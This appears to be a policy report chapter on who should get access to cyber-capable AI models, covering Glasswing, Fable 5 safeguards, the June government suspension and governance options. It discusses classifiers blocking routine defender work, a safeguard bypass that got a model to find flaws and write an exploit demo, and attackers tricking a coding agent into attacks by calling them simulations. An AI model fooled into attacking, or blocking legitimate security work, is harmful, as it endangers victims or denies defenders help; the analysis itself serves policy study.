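Comparing Glasswing members with non-members would be misleading. Anthropic chose organisations with important software and good security, so members probably patched faster than others even before they had the model. They are also larger targets, which could make them look less safe. A fair comparison would match organisations of similar size, industry and past patching speed, and measure each before and after it got access.

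Because admissions were staggered, researchers could partly solve this problem by comparing the June group with similar organisations that got access only in October, over the months when only the June group had it. The comparison would be better if the order of admission were random. A developer with more qualified applicants than it can review at once could draw lots to decide who goes first, without reducing the total number admitted. Operators facing an urgent threat could be exempt from the draw.

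Shared software complicates both designs. If a member repairs a flaw in the Linux kernel, organisations outside the programme get the patch too. This makes the two groups look more alike, so comparing them misses the benefit to outsiders, which was the main argument for starting with suppliers. Researchers could measure the direct benefit in code that only one organisation uses. For shared components, they could compare projects that Anthropic scanned early with similar ones that it scanned late.

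The comparison would also need to use the same definitions for every organisation. For each flaw, researchers would want the dates of its confirmation, report and patch release, and the share of affected systems that had installed the patch after 30, 90 and 180 days. They should include unrepaired flaws, because leaving them out probably shortened Anthropic's two-week average. A person rather than the model should rate each flaw's severity. Organisations without the restricted model should get a public model and the same amount of practical help, so that the comparison isolates the restricted model's value.

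Break-ins are the outcome that matters most, but they may be too rare to measure in groups of this size. Suppose 5% of organisations have a serious break-in each year and access cuts that to 2.5%. A study would need about 900 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, and Glasswing had about 200 members in total. In a smaller study, researchers could hire testers to attack both groups' systems with a model like GLM-5.3, with the owners' permission, and count how many they get into.

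## Would wider release serve defenders better?

Anthropic let ordinary security teams apply for direct use of Mythos only after attackers could download a model of similar skill. It could have opened access sooner in several ways without making the model downloadable, and by autumn it was using three of them. The public could buy the model behind Mythos as Fable, companies could use it through a scanning tool, and verified defenders could use it directly.

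The table runs roughly from the narrowest option to the widest.

| Option | Example | Defenders who gain most | What an attacker gains | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Mythos Preview in April | Large suppliers and their customers | Little, without stealing an account or the model | Other defenders wait while attackers find substitutes |
| Product-mediated access | Claude Security | Companies that write their own software | Lists of flaws, if the tool accepts somebody else's code | The tool cannot examine what it was not built for |
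| Broad verified access | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Trained security teams of any size | A defender's permissions, through a false or stolen identity | Checks admit impostors or turn away honest applicants |
| Public release with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | Programmers and general IT staff | Ordinary coding help, and more if the safeguards fail | Users bypass the safeguards, or the safeguards block honest work |
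| Open weights | GLM-5.3 | Teams with their own engineers and hardware | The whole model, with nobody watching | Nobody can withdraw it |

### Fable 5 put the Mythos model on public sale

Fable 5 is the main example of public release with safeguards. It is the version of Mythos 5 whose classifiers pass flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. SC Media reported that Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks written by automated testing systems.

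Fable 5's classifiers block much of its offensive capability. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* cites Anthropic's results on two tests of offensive skill. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test based on Firefox vulnerabilities and 83.8% of the time on CyberGym, while Fable 5 scored zero on both. For these tests, Anthropic had Fable block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the zeros apply only to attackers who make their requests openly.

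Other tests measured how well Fable resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour at once. Anthropic reported that outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one before launch and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. An unnamed partner sent Fable single harmful requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and the model complied with none. Real attackers can hold longer conversations. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Anthropic claimed that Fable resisted every attack on the more complex and realistic tasks, but did not claim this for the others.

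Within three days of the launch, the American government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards, and it ordered restrictions that took both models offline until the end of the month. The researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

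Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but the comparison is persuasive. An attacker who used the bypass would have got only what a free model could supply. But the result is awkward for Anthropic, because it means Fable's safeguards were denying honest users help that attackers could get elsewhere.

Distillation, or training another model on Fable's answers, could reproduce some of Fable's abilities in a model without safeguards. Anthropic considers this an industrial-scale problem, and Help Net Security reports that the company's newer techniques cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. What remains could still matter if a distiller can open more accounts.

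Attackers have already used deception to bypass the safeguards on other public tools. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes how hackers told the Cursor coding agent in August that a break-in was a simulation, then used the agent to attack seven companies.

### What can a defender do with Fable?

After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

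| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, assessing industrial control, telecoms or payment systems | Block |
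| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of physical processes, hiding from security software | Block |

Infrastructure operators lose more under these rules than most customers do. A water utility can ask Fable to explain a suspicious log entry or plan a patch installation. But if it asks for a security assessment of its own pump controllers, the classifiers should block the request because they can't distinguish the utility from an attacker.

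Anthropic also aims to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, which limits how much the public release could help defenders. Fable gave everyone better help with programming and reading logs, but Anthropic withheld the ability to find vulnerabilities that had made Mythos worth restricting.

### How often do the safeguards get in the way?

At launch, classifiers blocked requests in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. That figure is an average over all customers, most of whom were not doing security work. If security work made up 3% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall figure could still be below 5%. The figure also includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it is not a false-positive rate.

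Security teams reported far more interruptions. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*, quotes Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai, whose tests found that routine terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" often triggered the switch to Opus. O'Connor (2026), in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, describes several weeks of testing with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia, in which even slightly security-related questions sent them back to Opus 4.8, as did some unrelated to security. These reports come from a few specialists, none of whom published a rate of interruptions.

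Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's margin larger than that of any earlier model. The classifier it added after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security, a consultancy that had opposed the change, objected that defenders do this work every day.

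The number of interruptions then fell twice. Axios reported on 1 September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the new release. In early tests of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks of all kinds. A user who got both reductions in full would see about 84% fewer cybersecurity blocks than in the summer, but the two figures come from different measurements, so few users will have seen exactly that.

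Le Goff cautions in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that users cannot tell from Anthropic's reported 55% reduction in false positives how likely the model is to block their own requests. An independent tester who asked Fable 5.2 for a plan to harden an application still got an answer from Opus 4.8. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* reports that the previous version's safeguards treated a user's request for access to a cloud server as high-risk, although Fable itself had set up the cloud account.

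A fall in blocks does not necessarily mean that the classifiers have become more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the others will stop 99 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. If Anthropic loosens it so that it catches 98% and wrongly blocks 4%, total blocks fall by about 59%. Almost 6,000 more harmless requests get through, and attackers get two requests through instead of one.

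Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1, which would mean it avoided this trade-off. To check that claim, outsiders would need to know the rate of missed attacks as well as the number of blocks.

### What does a block cost?

When a defender's request to Fable is blocked, Opus 4.8, which is also a capable model, answers instead. The loss is greatest on difficult problems, which are the ones people would choose Fable for. In Khera's view, the safeguards lock security professionals out when they most need the model. Automated scans can suffer in a less obvious way, because different models may have examined different parts of the program.

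Some customers respond by looking for other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they move to an open-weight model, the developer can no longer monitor their use.

A defender without approval may do better to start with another public model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 also hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 did. When Opus 5 or 5.5 hands off a request, Anthropic charges the older model's rate for the replacement answer and credits the customer for cached text they can no longer use. Customers can also report wrongly blocked security work to Anthropic. Opus 5.5 is close to Mythos 5.2 in skill. Mythos did better at rediscovering known flaws, but Mediasat points to a footnote in which Anthropic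 rates the two as roughly equal on its other evaluations. Opus took the rediscovery test with safeguards disabled, so an ordinary customer would get less from it.

Approval for Anthropic's lowest tier relaxes the blocks and should take a few days. False positives therefore mainly harm defenders who cannot meet the login rules, have never heard of the programme, or discover an intruder before applying.

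### A scan without access to the model

Product-mediated access avoids much of this problem by limiting what the customer can ask for. Anthropic argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model towards something harmful. A user who can only receive a patch or an alert has far less opportunity to do that.

An administrator at a company on the Enterprise plan first turns on Claude Security. A user then picks a source code repository and starts a scan. Mythos reads the code and returns a list of suspected flaws, each with a standard category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The user can then make the repair in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, using whichever models the company already has there. A person must review and approve every patch.

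At no point can the user write to Mythos directly, and running a scan doesn't unlock the model in any other product.

Tools from Anthropic's partners follow the same pattern. A security vendor builds an interface for one task, such as suggesting patches, and runs Mythos in the background. The customer sees only the suggested patches and cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic and the vendor also check that the model stays within its task. Hospitals and utilities that already use such a vendor could benefit without learning a new tool, though the vendor would decide which tasks to offer.

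Finished tools can lead to repairs. OpenAI's Codex Security, a similar product, examines a program, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. In April, OpenAI said the tool had helped fix more than 3,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. It did not say how many flaws the tool had found, so the repair rate cannot be calculated from this figure.

An attacker gains much less from a scanner than from the model itself, but a report that explains where a flaw lies may still help them develop an exploit. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for code that the customer owns, but a criminal with an Enterprise account could submit a copy of a popular open-source program. Preventing this depends on how well Anthropic checks its Enterprise customers and detects suspicious scans.

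#### Pumps, controllers and other people's code

Claude Security works on source code, but a utility usually has only the compiled version of the software in its control equipment. Approved users could examine compiled software with GPT-5.4-Cyber, but TecnoAndroid reports that the public Fable 5.2 still blocks some vulnerability research on compiled files. Even a perfect code review would not reveal an exposed connection or a default password.

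A water utility with an Enterprise plan could therefore use Claude Security on its customer website or on scripts its staff have written. The manufacturer would still have to fix the software in the utility's pumps. Partner tools that monitor a network for intruders could provide some of the missing protection.

### OpenAI argued for breadth and kept a restricted model

OpenAI has made the fullest case for broad verified access in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan published three weeks after Glasswing. The plan argues that attackers will not wait, that existing models already help them, and that advanced capabilities will almost certainly spread around the world. It proposes approving defenders at every level, from people securing their own code to companies that protect millions of users, with stricter checks for more powerful tools. It rejects both unrestricted release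 and limiting access to a few selected organisations.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet in the same announcement it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. OpenAI also gave that model to American and British government testers. On 7 May it restricted the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

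An example from OpenAI helps explain the apparent contradiction. The company compared how its three levels of access handled a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered ways to detect affected systems. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and ran it against a practice server, a test that lets a defender check that a patch works. When the user asked for a test against a live address, only GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack.

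OpenAI restricted that first preview because the model would agree to more requests, not because it expected the model to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI therefore favored broad access for defensive work but kept attack work for a smaller group.

Broad verification gives a small but skilled security firm the same chance of access as a large one, but it also creates more accounts to steal. Suppose that one approval in a thousand goes to an impostor or to someone who later loses control of the account. A list of 200 organisations then has an 18% chance of including at least one such case, and a list of 2,000 has an 86% chance. The harm would depend on how quickly the developer noticed the misuse and what the account's tier allowed. A short list is not safe either, since there have been reports of unauthorised access to restricted models.

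Verification does little for organisations that could not use the model anyway. OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to operate these models. It intends to reach them through security vendors, managed services, sector bodies and programmes supported by CISA. Although OpenAI is the leading advocate of broad access, it therefore recommends something close to product-mediated access for the weakest defenders.

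### What would open weights add?

A defender who downloads a model can use it without anyone's approval and without classifiers run by the developer. The model can run on the defender's own computers, which keeps the details of an unpatched system in-house. Hosted models often don't allow this. At launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that this brought safety monitoring close to potential government visibility. Anthropic has since made exceptions for some customers.

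A downloaded model also keeps working if the developer or a government later decides to withdraw access. O'Connor drew this lesson from the June suspension and advises security teams to keep a replacement ready for any model they rely on.

Attackers get all the same advantages. They can retrain the model to remove refusals, and no company can see what they do with it or cancel their accounts. Defenders who use Chinese models face another risk, according to O'Connor. These models restrict politically sensitive subjects, and an attacker could deliberately trigger those restrictions to disrupt a defender's automated malware analysis.

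Organisations with the fewest staff, such as a town with one technician, would gain least from open weights. Somebody has to install the model, connect it to the right tools and pay for the hardware, and a small utility would probably have to buy all of this from a vendor. The vendor could supply the same service with a hosted model, so open weights are a poor way to reach these organisations. Open weights do help capable defenders who need privacy or independence.

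### How much can 200 organisations do?

Supporters of wider release point to the number of organisations that restricted access leaves out. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security, in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He thinks defenders can match attackers' speed only when everyone can use the model on their own code and infrastructure.

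Boehm's point is strongest for private software. A bank's payment system or a city's permit database may run nowhere else, and no Glasswing partner will ever repair it. The count matters less for shared software, because one repair to an operating system can protect millions of machines. A closed list can therefore cover much of the world's shared software while leaving almost all private software unexamined.

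Wider release also looks better if attackers already have what they need. O'Connor and Roccia argue that a model's tools, memory, instructions and connections to other systems matter more than the model itself. Skilled attackers had equipped earlier models this way well before Mythos, so restricting Mythos mainly slows defenders who lack the engineers to do the same.

O'Connor's own account weakens this argument. He writes that Mythos reduced the engineering the work requires, which would help an understaffed hospital but also a criminal who could never have built the equipment himself. Restricting access may do little to stop a foreign intelligence service but still keep out many less skilled attackers, at least until an equivalent model can be downloaded.

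The case for keeping ordinary defenders out becomes much weaker once attackers can do some of the same work with an open-weight model. From August, a defender without access to Mythos could face an attacker using GLM-5.3. Restricting the newest Mythos still denied attackers whatever it could do beyond GLM-5.3. But it protected very little to stop security teams from using Mythos for tasks that anyone could do with an open-weight model.

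### Repairs set the pace

The best argument for restriction is that wider release helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster without adding anyone to fix them. Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the security company Bonfy.AI, told Mitchell that Mythos Preview built working exploits for a published flaw in under a day. He contrasted this with Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw, which is probably too short.

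More people with scanners could make that queue worse. If 1,000 companies scan the same open-source library, they will find many of the same flaws, and its maintainers may get the same report hundreds of times. A small group of approved users can at least coordinate their reports.

The argument is weaker for companies that control their own code, since Claude Security's early customers fixed flaws quickly even with a public model. Wider access seems to help most where the person who receives a finding can also fix the flaw. That favours wide access to scanners for private code and a more coordinated approach to shared components.

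Supporters of restriction also argue that release cannot be undone, which is strictly true only of open weights. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did when it removed every customer's access to Fable 5 in June and restored it in July. But it cannot withdraw exploits people have already written with the model, or a rival model trained on its answers. A developer that starts with a narrow release can still widen it later, whereas one that publishes the weights can no longer control who uses the model.

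Starting with a narrow release can also do irreversible harm, because a hospital may suffer a break-in while it waits for access. The developer also has to decide again with every new model how long to wait before widening access. Mozilla had used successive versions of Claude all year to look for flaws in Firefox, and each version left fewer and subtler ones to find. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, released only a few months earlier.

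## Who should decide who gets access?

For most defenders, the company that makes the model decides. Anthropic and OpenAI write the criteria, review the applications and can take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The main exception is Specialized Access, Anthropic's tier for testing systems such as power grids. The American government takes part in every review for that tier.

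Some members of Congress wanted clearer rules before the government had any formal role. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations to Project Glasswing. In a letter of 13 May, 35 House members from both parties asked the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, for consistent criteria on when to expand, limit or delay access (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They wanted a voluntary framework that would set out who is eligible, how developers check applicants, what users may do with the models and how users lose access.

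### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order on the subject three weeks later. Press accounts differ on whether it makes government review mandatory. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reported that the order "requires" a 30-day review, while CyberScoop's Otto described a voluntary framework "requiring" developers to submit their models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the order as encouraging early access without requiring it.

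The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Under the order, these provisions cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

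The order puts the government's 30 days before release to other trusted partners, which could delay the first defenders' access. PPC Land instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. Glasswing's launch partners had about 116 to 146 days before attackers could download a similar model. If the government had taken the first 30, the partners would have had 86 to 116. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). If the government had taken all 90, the partners would have had 26 to 56.

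Another part of the order could widen access by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate scanning and patch distribution.

### The June suspension

Ten days after the order, the government turned to export controls. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The ban included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

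The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export-control powers of its kind. It followed Amazon's report of a way around Fable's safeguards, which officials feared hostile users could also get around. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws.

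The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* notes that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings to Cairncross and two cabinet secretaries. Amazon has little obvious reason to want a product it has invested in withdrawn, which makes its warning more credible. But the warning reached the government through a private conversation between executives and officials, and a smaller company with the same evidence might not have been heard.

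Two weeks later, a Commerce Department letter allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Wingrove and Metz (2026) note in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter kept the ban on Fable, even though Fable was the version with more safeguards. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

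OpenAI limited its own release during the same weeks, offering GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved the partners. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) notes that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

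Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### What the suspension cost defenders

American organisations that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June or soon after had gone without it for at least two weeks. Members who joined Glasswing on 2 June had at most 60 to 90 days before an open-weight equivalent appeared, so two weeks was between 16% and 23% of their head start. The loss was smaller for organisations that still had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Foreign partners generally waited longer for Mythos 5.

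Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that many companies were still using Mythos to find flaws and test defensive routines when access stopped. She also warned that restrictions on foreign nationals can split security teams. Even if Anthropic could have checked nationality, an American software company would have had to lock out its foreign engineers, including those who patch its product.

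Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that by 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the suspension. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the bypass allowed only code review that other models could already do.

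According to SC Media, Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, argued that the letter contradicted itself, because defenders lose little without these models if the models are nothing special. He added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because it was open only to Glasswing members. There is good evidence for the signatories' claim about the bypass, since Anthropic later reproduced its results with much weaker models. But that is little evidence of what Mythos can do without its safeguards, and in Anthropic's April tests it had built far more working exploits than the company's next-best model.

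### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now controls the release of frontier models in practice. It says the action against Anthropic showed every developer what could happen to a company that refused a request, even though no single step created a licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* takes a similar view and cites an Axios report that officials issued the directive after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release.

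The main argument against calling it a licence is legal. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit would need authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress, and that the courts would quickly block one that had neither. But the courts offer little protection against a short suspension. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by complying and negotiating, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. The order's promise not to create a licence made no difference either, because the Commerce Department acted under its export-control powers.

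"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June, when two developers needed the government's consent to sell their newest models as planned. It is less clear whether the term fits later releases, because outsiders cannot read the framework's text to see whether it only arranges tests or lets officials hold a model back.

Secrecy also makes favouritism difficult to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration quietly approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. The June dispute did show signs of politics. Axios reported that the administration was calling a security researcher a "radical Democrat" after Anthropic brought in the researcher to assess Amazon's findings. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expects companies to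 spend their resources "competing for political favors" instead of building better tools.

The government's expertise is uneven. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico that officials had not hired the experts they needed and that approvals were "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reported. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that CISA has lost nearly all its senior career officials and that the Treasury, which the order gives a leading role, knows banking threats better than AI. But the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does test models. Anthropic says the center examined Fable's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

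Most of the critics accept some government power over access. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The open letter's signatories asked for public rule-making and enough time to fix a problem before any penalty, according to Defense One (2026).

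Such a process would need a standard for deciding when a bypass is serious. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Bypasses would be scored on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use, and how easily someone could learn them. The Amazon technique should score low on the first measure. A shared scale would make decisions easier to predict, but companies are drafting this one for use on their own products, so someone else should have the final say on the scores.

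### Are developers picking winners among security firms?

Access decisions can shape competition even when the government plays no part in them. Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, and Axios observed in June that they now also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Some have since treated approval as a selling point. In August, the trade press reported that Anthropic had accepted the security company ArmorCode into its verification programme (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

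CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, while a rival outside Glasswing could not apply for a Mythos model until October. That gave the two companies a half-year head start in learning to use the tool and telling customers about it. Three other launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

None of this proves favouritism. Anthropic justified its choices by the number of people who depend on a partner's software, and a list based on reach would include the same large companies as a list based on commercial ties. To tell which basis Anthropic used, outsiders would need to know whether it turned down comparable companies with which it had no commercial ties. Anthropic has never published the names of most early members, or of any unsuccessful applicants.

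Anthropic's own security product creates a more direct conflict of interest. Claude Security began scanning customers' code with Mythos 5 in August. A competitor that wanted to sell a Mythos-based scanner needed either a partnership with Anthropic or approval under the verification programme, which began reviewing such products only after its October relaunch. Applicants must tell Anthropic, which may be a competitor, what their product does, who uses it and how.

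Competition law probably offers limited help. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that companies are free to choose whom they deal with, apart from narrow exceptions. European law is somewhat stricter with dominant companies, but under the *Bronner* ruling of 1998, a rival normally has to show that it cannot do without what it was refused. That would be hard to show while OpenAI and Google offer similar models. A developer could also defend a refusal on safety grounds. A complaint would have a better chance if a developer refused a qualified competitor while approving a similar firm that bought more of the developer's services.

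The House members who wrote to Cairncross asked whether antitrust law was stopping competitors from coordinating on vulnerabilities, and whether Congress should give them more protection. An exemption for sharing information about flaws could speed up repairs, but it should not cover agreements about which security firms get a model, because those would let the largest companies decide together who may compete with them.

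Anthropic has publicly answered concerns about selection with its list of criteria, and says it wants to reach defenders as widely as it responsibly can. OpenAI has objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves. Both companies have opened applications to many more firms since the spring, which weakens the objection to central selection for ordinary defensive work. The objection still applies to the higher tiers and to products built on the models, where developers have more discretion.

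### Other ways to decide

Each alternative would fix only some of these problems. The table gives a rough judgement of how they compare with the present system.

| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Foreign operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide (present system) | Days to weeks for most applicants | Strong on models, weaker on pumps and hospitals | Weak | Developer's choice, subject to American controls |
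| Independent body | Slow to set up | Has to recruit it | Strong, if it publishes its reasons | Could have a seat |
| Public process with agreed norms | Slow to agree, then quick | Broad | Moderate, since nobody enforces the norms | Norms can cross borders |
| Sector information-sharing centres | Quick where a centre exists | Strong on members' needs | Mainly to members | Need a centre of their own |
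| Public funding or purchase | Tied to budgets | Depends on the agency | Strong, through audits and legislators | Usually excluded |
| Published criteria with appeals | Quick to add | Keeps the developer's reviewers | Better, with outside review | Same rules, but controls still apply |

#### An independent body

In April, Anthropic wrote that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. It did not say whether that body would also choose who gets the models. The Brennan Center notes that Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test models and possibly license them.

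An independent body would have no product to sell, and it could publish the reasons for its decisions. But an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview appeared about four months after Glasswing began, and Congress would be unlikely to create an agency in that time, let alone staff it. An independent body might therefore do the most good by setting rules for future models and hearing disputes, leaving individual applications to someone who can decide them faster.

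#### A public process like vulnerability disclosure

Vaibhav Garg, who leads cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that private companies should not decide on their own who gets access. He compared the problem to the handling of software flaws in the 1990s, before the industry developed coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling vendors about a flaw before telling the public. Garg wants a similarly public and coordinated process for expanding access to models.

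A developer might have to announce at launch who can apply, when the next group can join, and what would justify a delay. Companies in different countries could adopt these norms without waiting for a treaty.

A process for granting access to models would be harder to enforce than vulnerability disclosure. If a vendor ignores a flaw, the researcher who found it can publish it, which gives the vendor a strong reason to act. A utility left waiting for a model can only complain, so the access process would need some other penalty, such as governments refusing to buy from developers that ignore the rules.

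#### Sector information-sharing centres

Many industries have a centre that collects warnings about attacks and passes them to members. These centres know which operators run old equipment and which can act on a report, so they could recommend members for access or run a model on their behalf. OpenAI's training pilot with MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local bodies, is a small step towards this.

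Information-sharing centres could start faster than a new agency, but they answer mainly to their members, and the operator that most needs help might never have joined. They also have little experience of detecting misuse of a frontier model, so the developer would still have to monitor accounts. The centres would need steady funding for the extra work, and MS-ISAC lost its federal support in 2025.

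#### Public money

The House letter asks the government to encourage free or cheap access for qualified maintainers, non-profit security groups and makers of widely used software. It also proposes that the federal government help operators with old systems or few security staff to test and install patches. The executive order tells the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws.

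Buying access with public money would let elected officials decide which operators get help first and would give auditors a record of the spending. But the developer would still have to approve any utility the government buys tokens for. Public budgets also take a long time to approve and can shrink. The White House's latest proposal would cut CISA's budget by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center.

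#### Published criteria and an appeal

Anthropic already publishes criteria and target times. The quickest improvement would be to also give each rejected applicant a specific reason and let an outside panel review disputed cases.

The appeals panel's workload need not be large. If a developer rejects 10% of 10,000 applications and a fifth of the rejected applicants appeal, the panel would hear 200 appeals. At three hours each, these would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. Reviewers would have to withhold some reasons for rejection from applicants, because an impostor could use a detailed explanation to prepare a better false application, but the panel could see the full file.

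Publishing approval rates by applicants' size and whether they are already customers would help outsiders check for favouritism. The House letter also raises the possibility of federal accreditation for defenders. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted it, a small security firm would have to prove its identity and competence only once.

An appeals process would most help small firms that have a good case but no contacts at the developer. It would not help a utility that lacks the staff to apply, so it would work best alongside sector centres and public funding. It would also offer no protection against a government order to the developer.

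### Operators outside the United States

American decisions about access also affect organisations in many other countries. ComplexDiscovery lists 14 countries, from Australia and India to Sweden and South Korea, with organisations that were reportedly part of Glasswing's June expansion. None of their governments had a formal say in the directive that removed access to Mythos 5 ten days later. Foreign applicants for Specialized Access also depend on a review in which the US government takes part.

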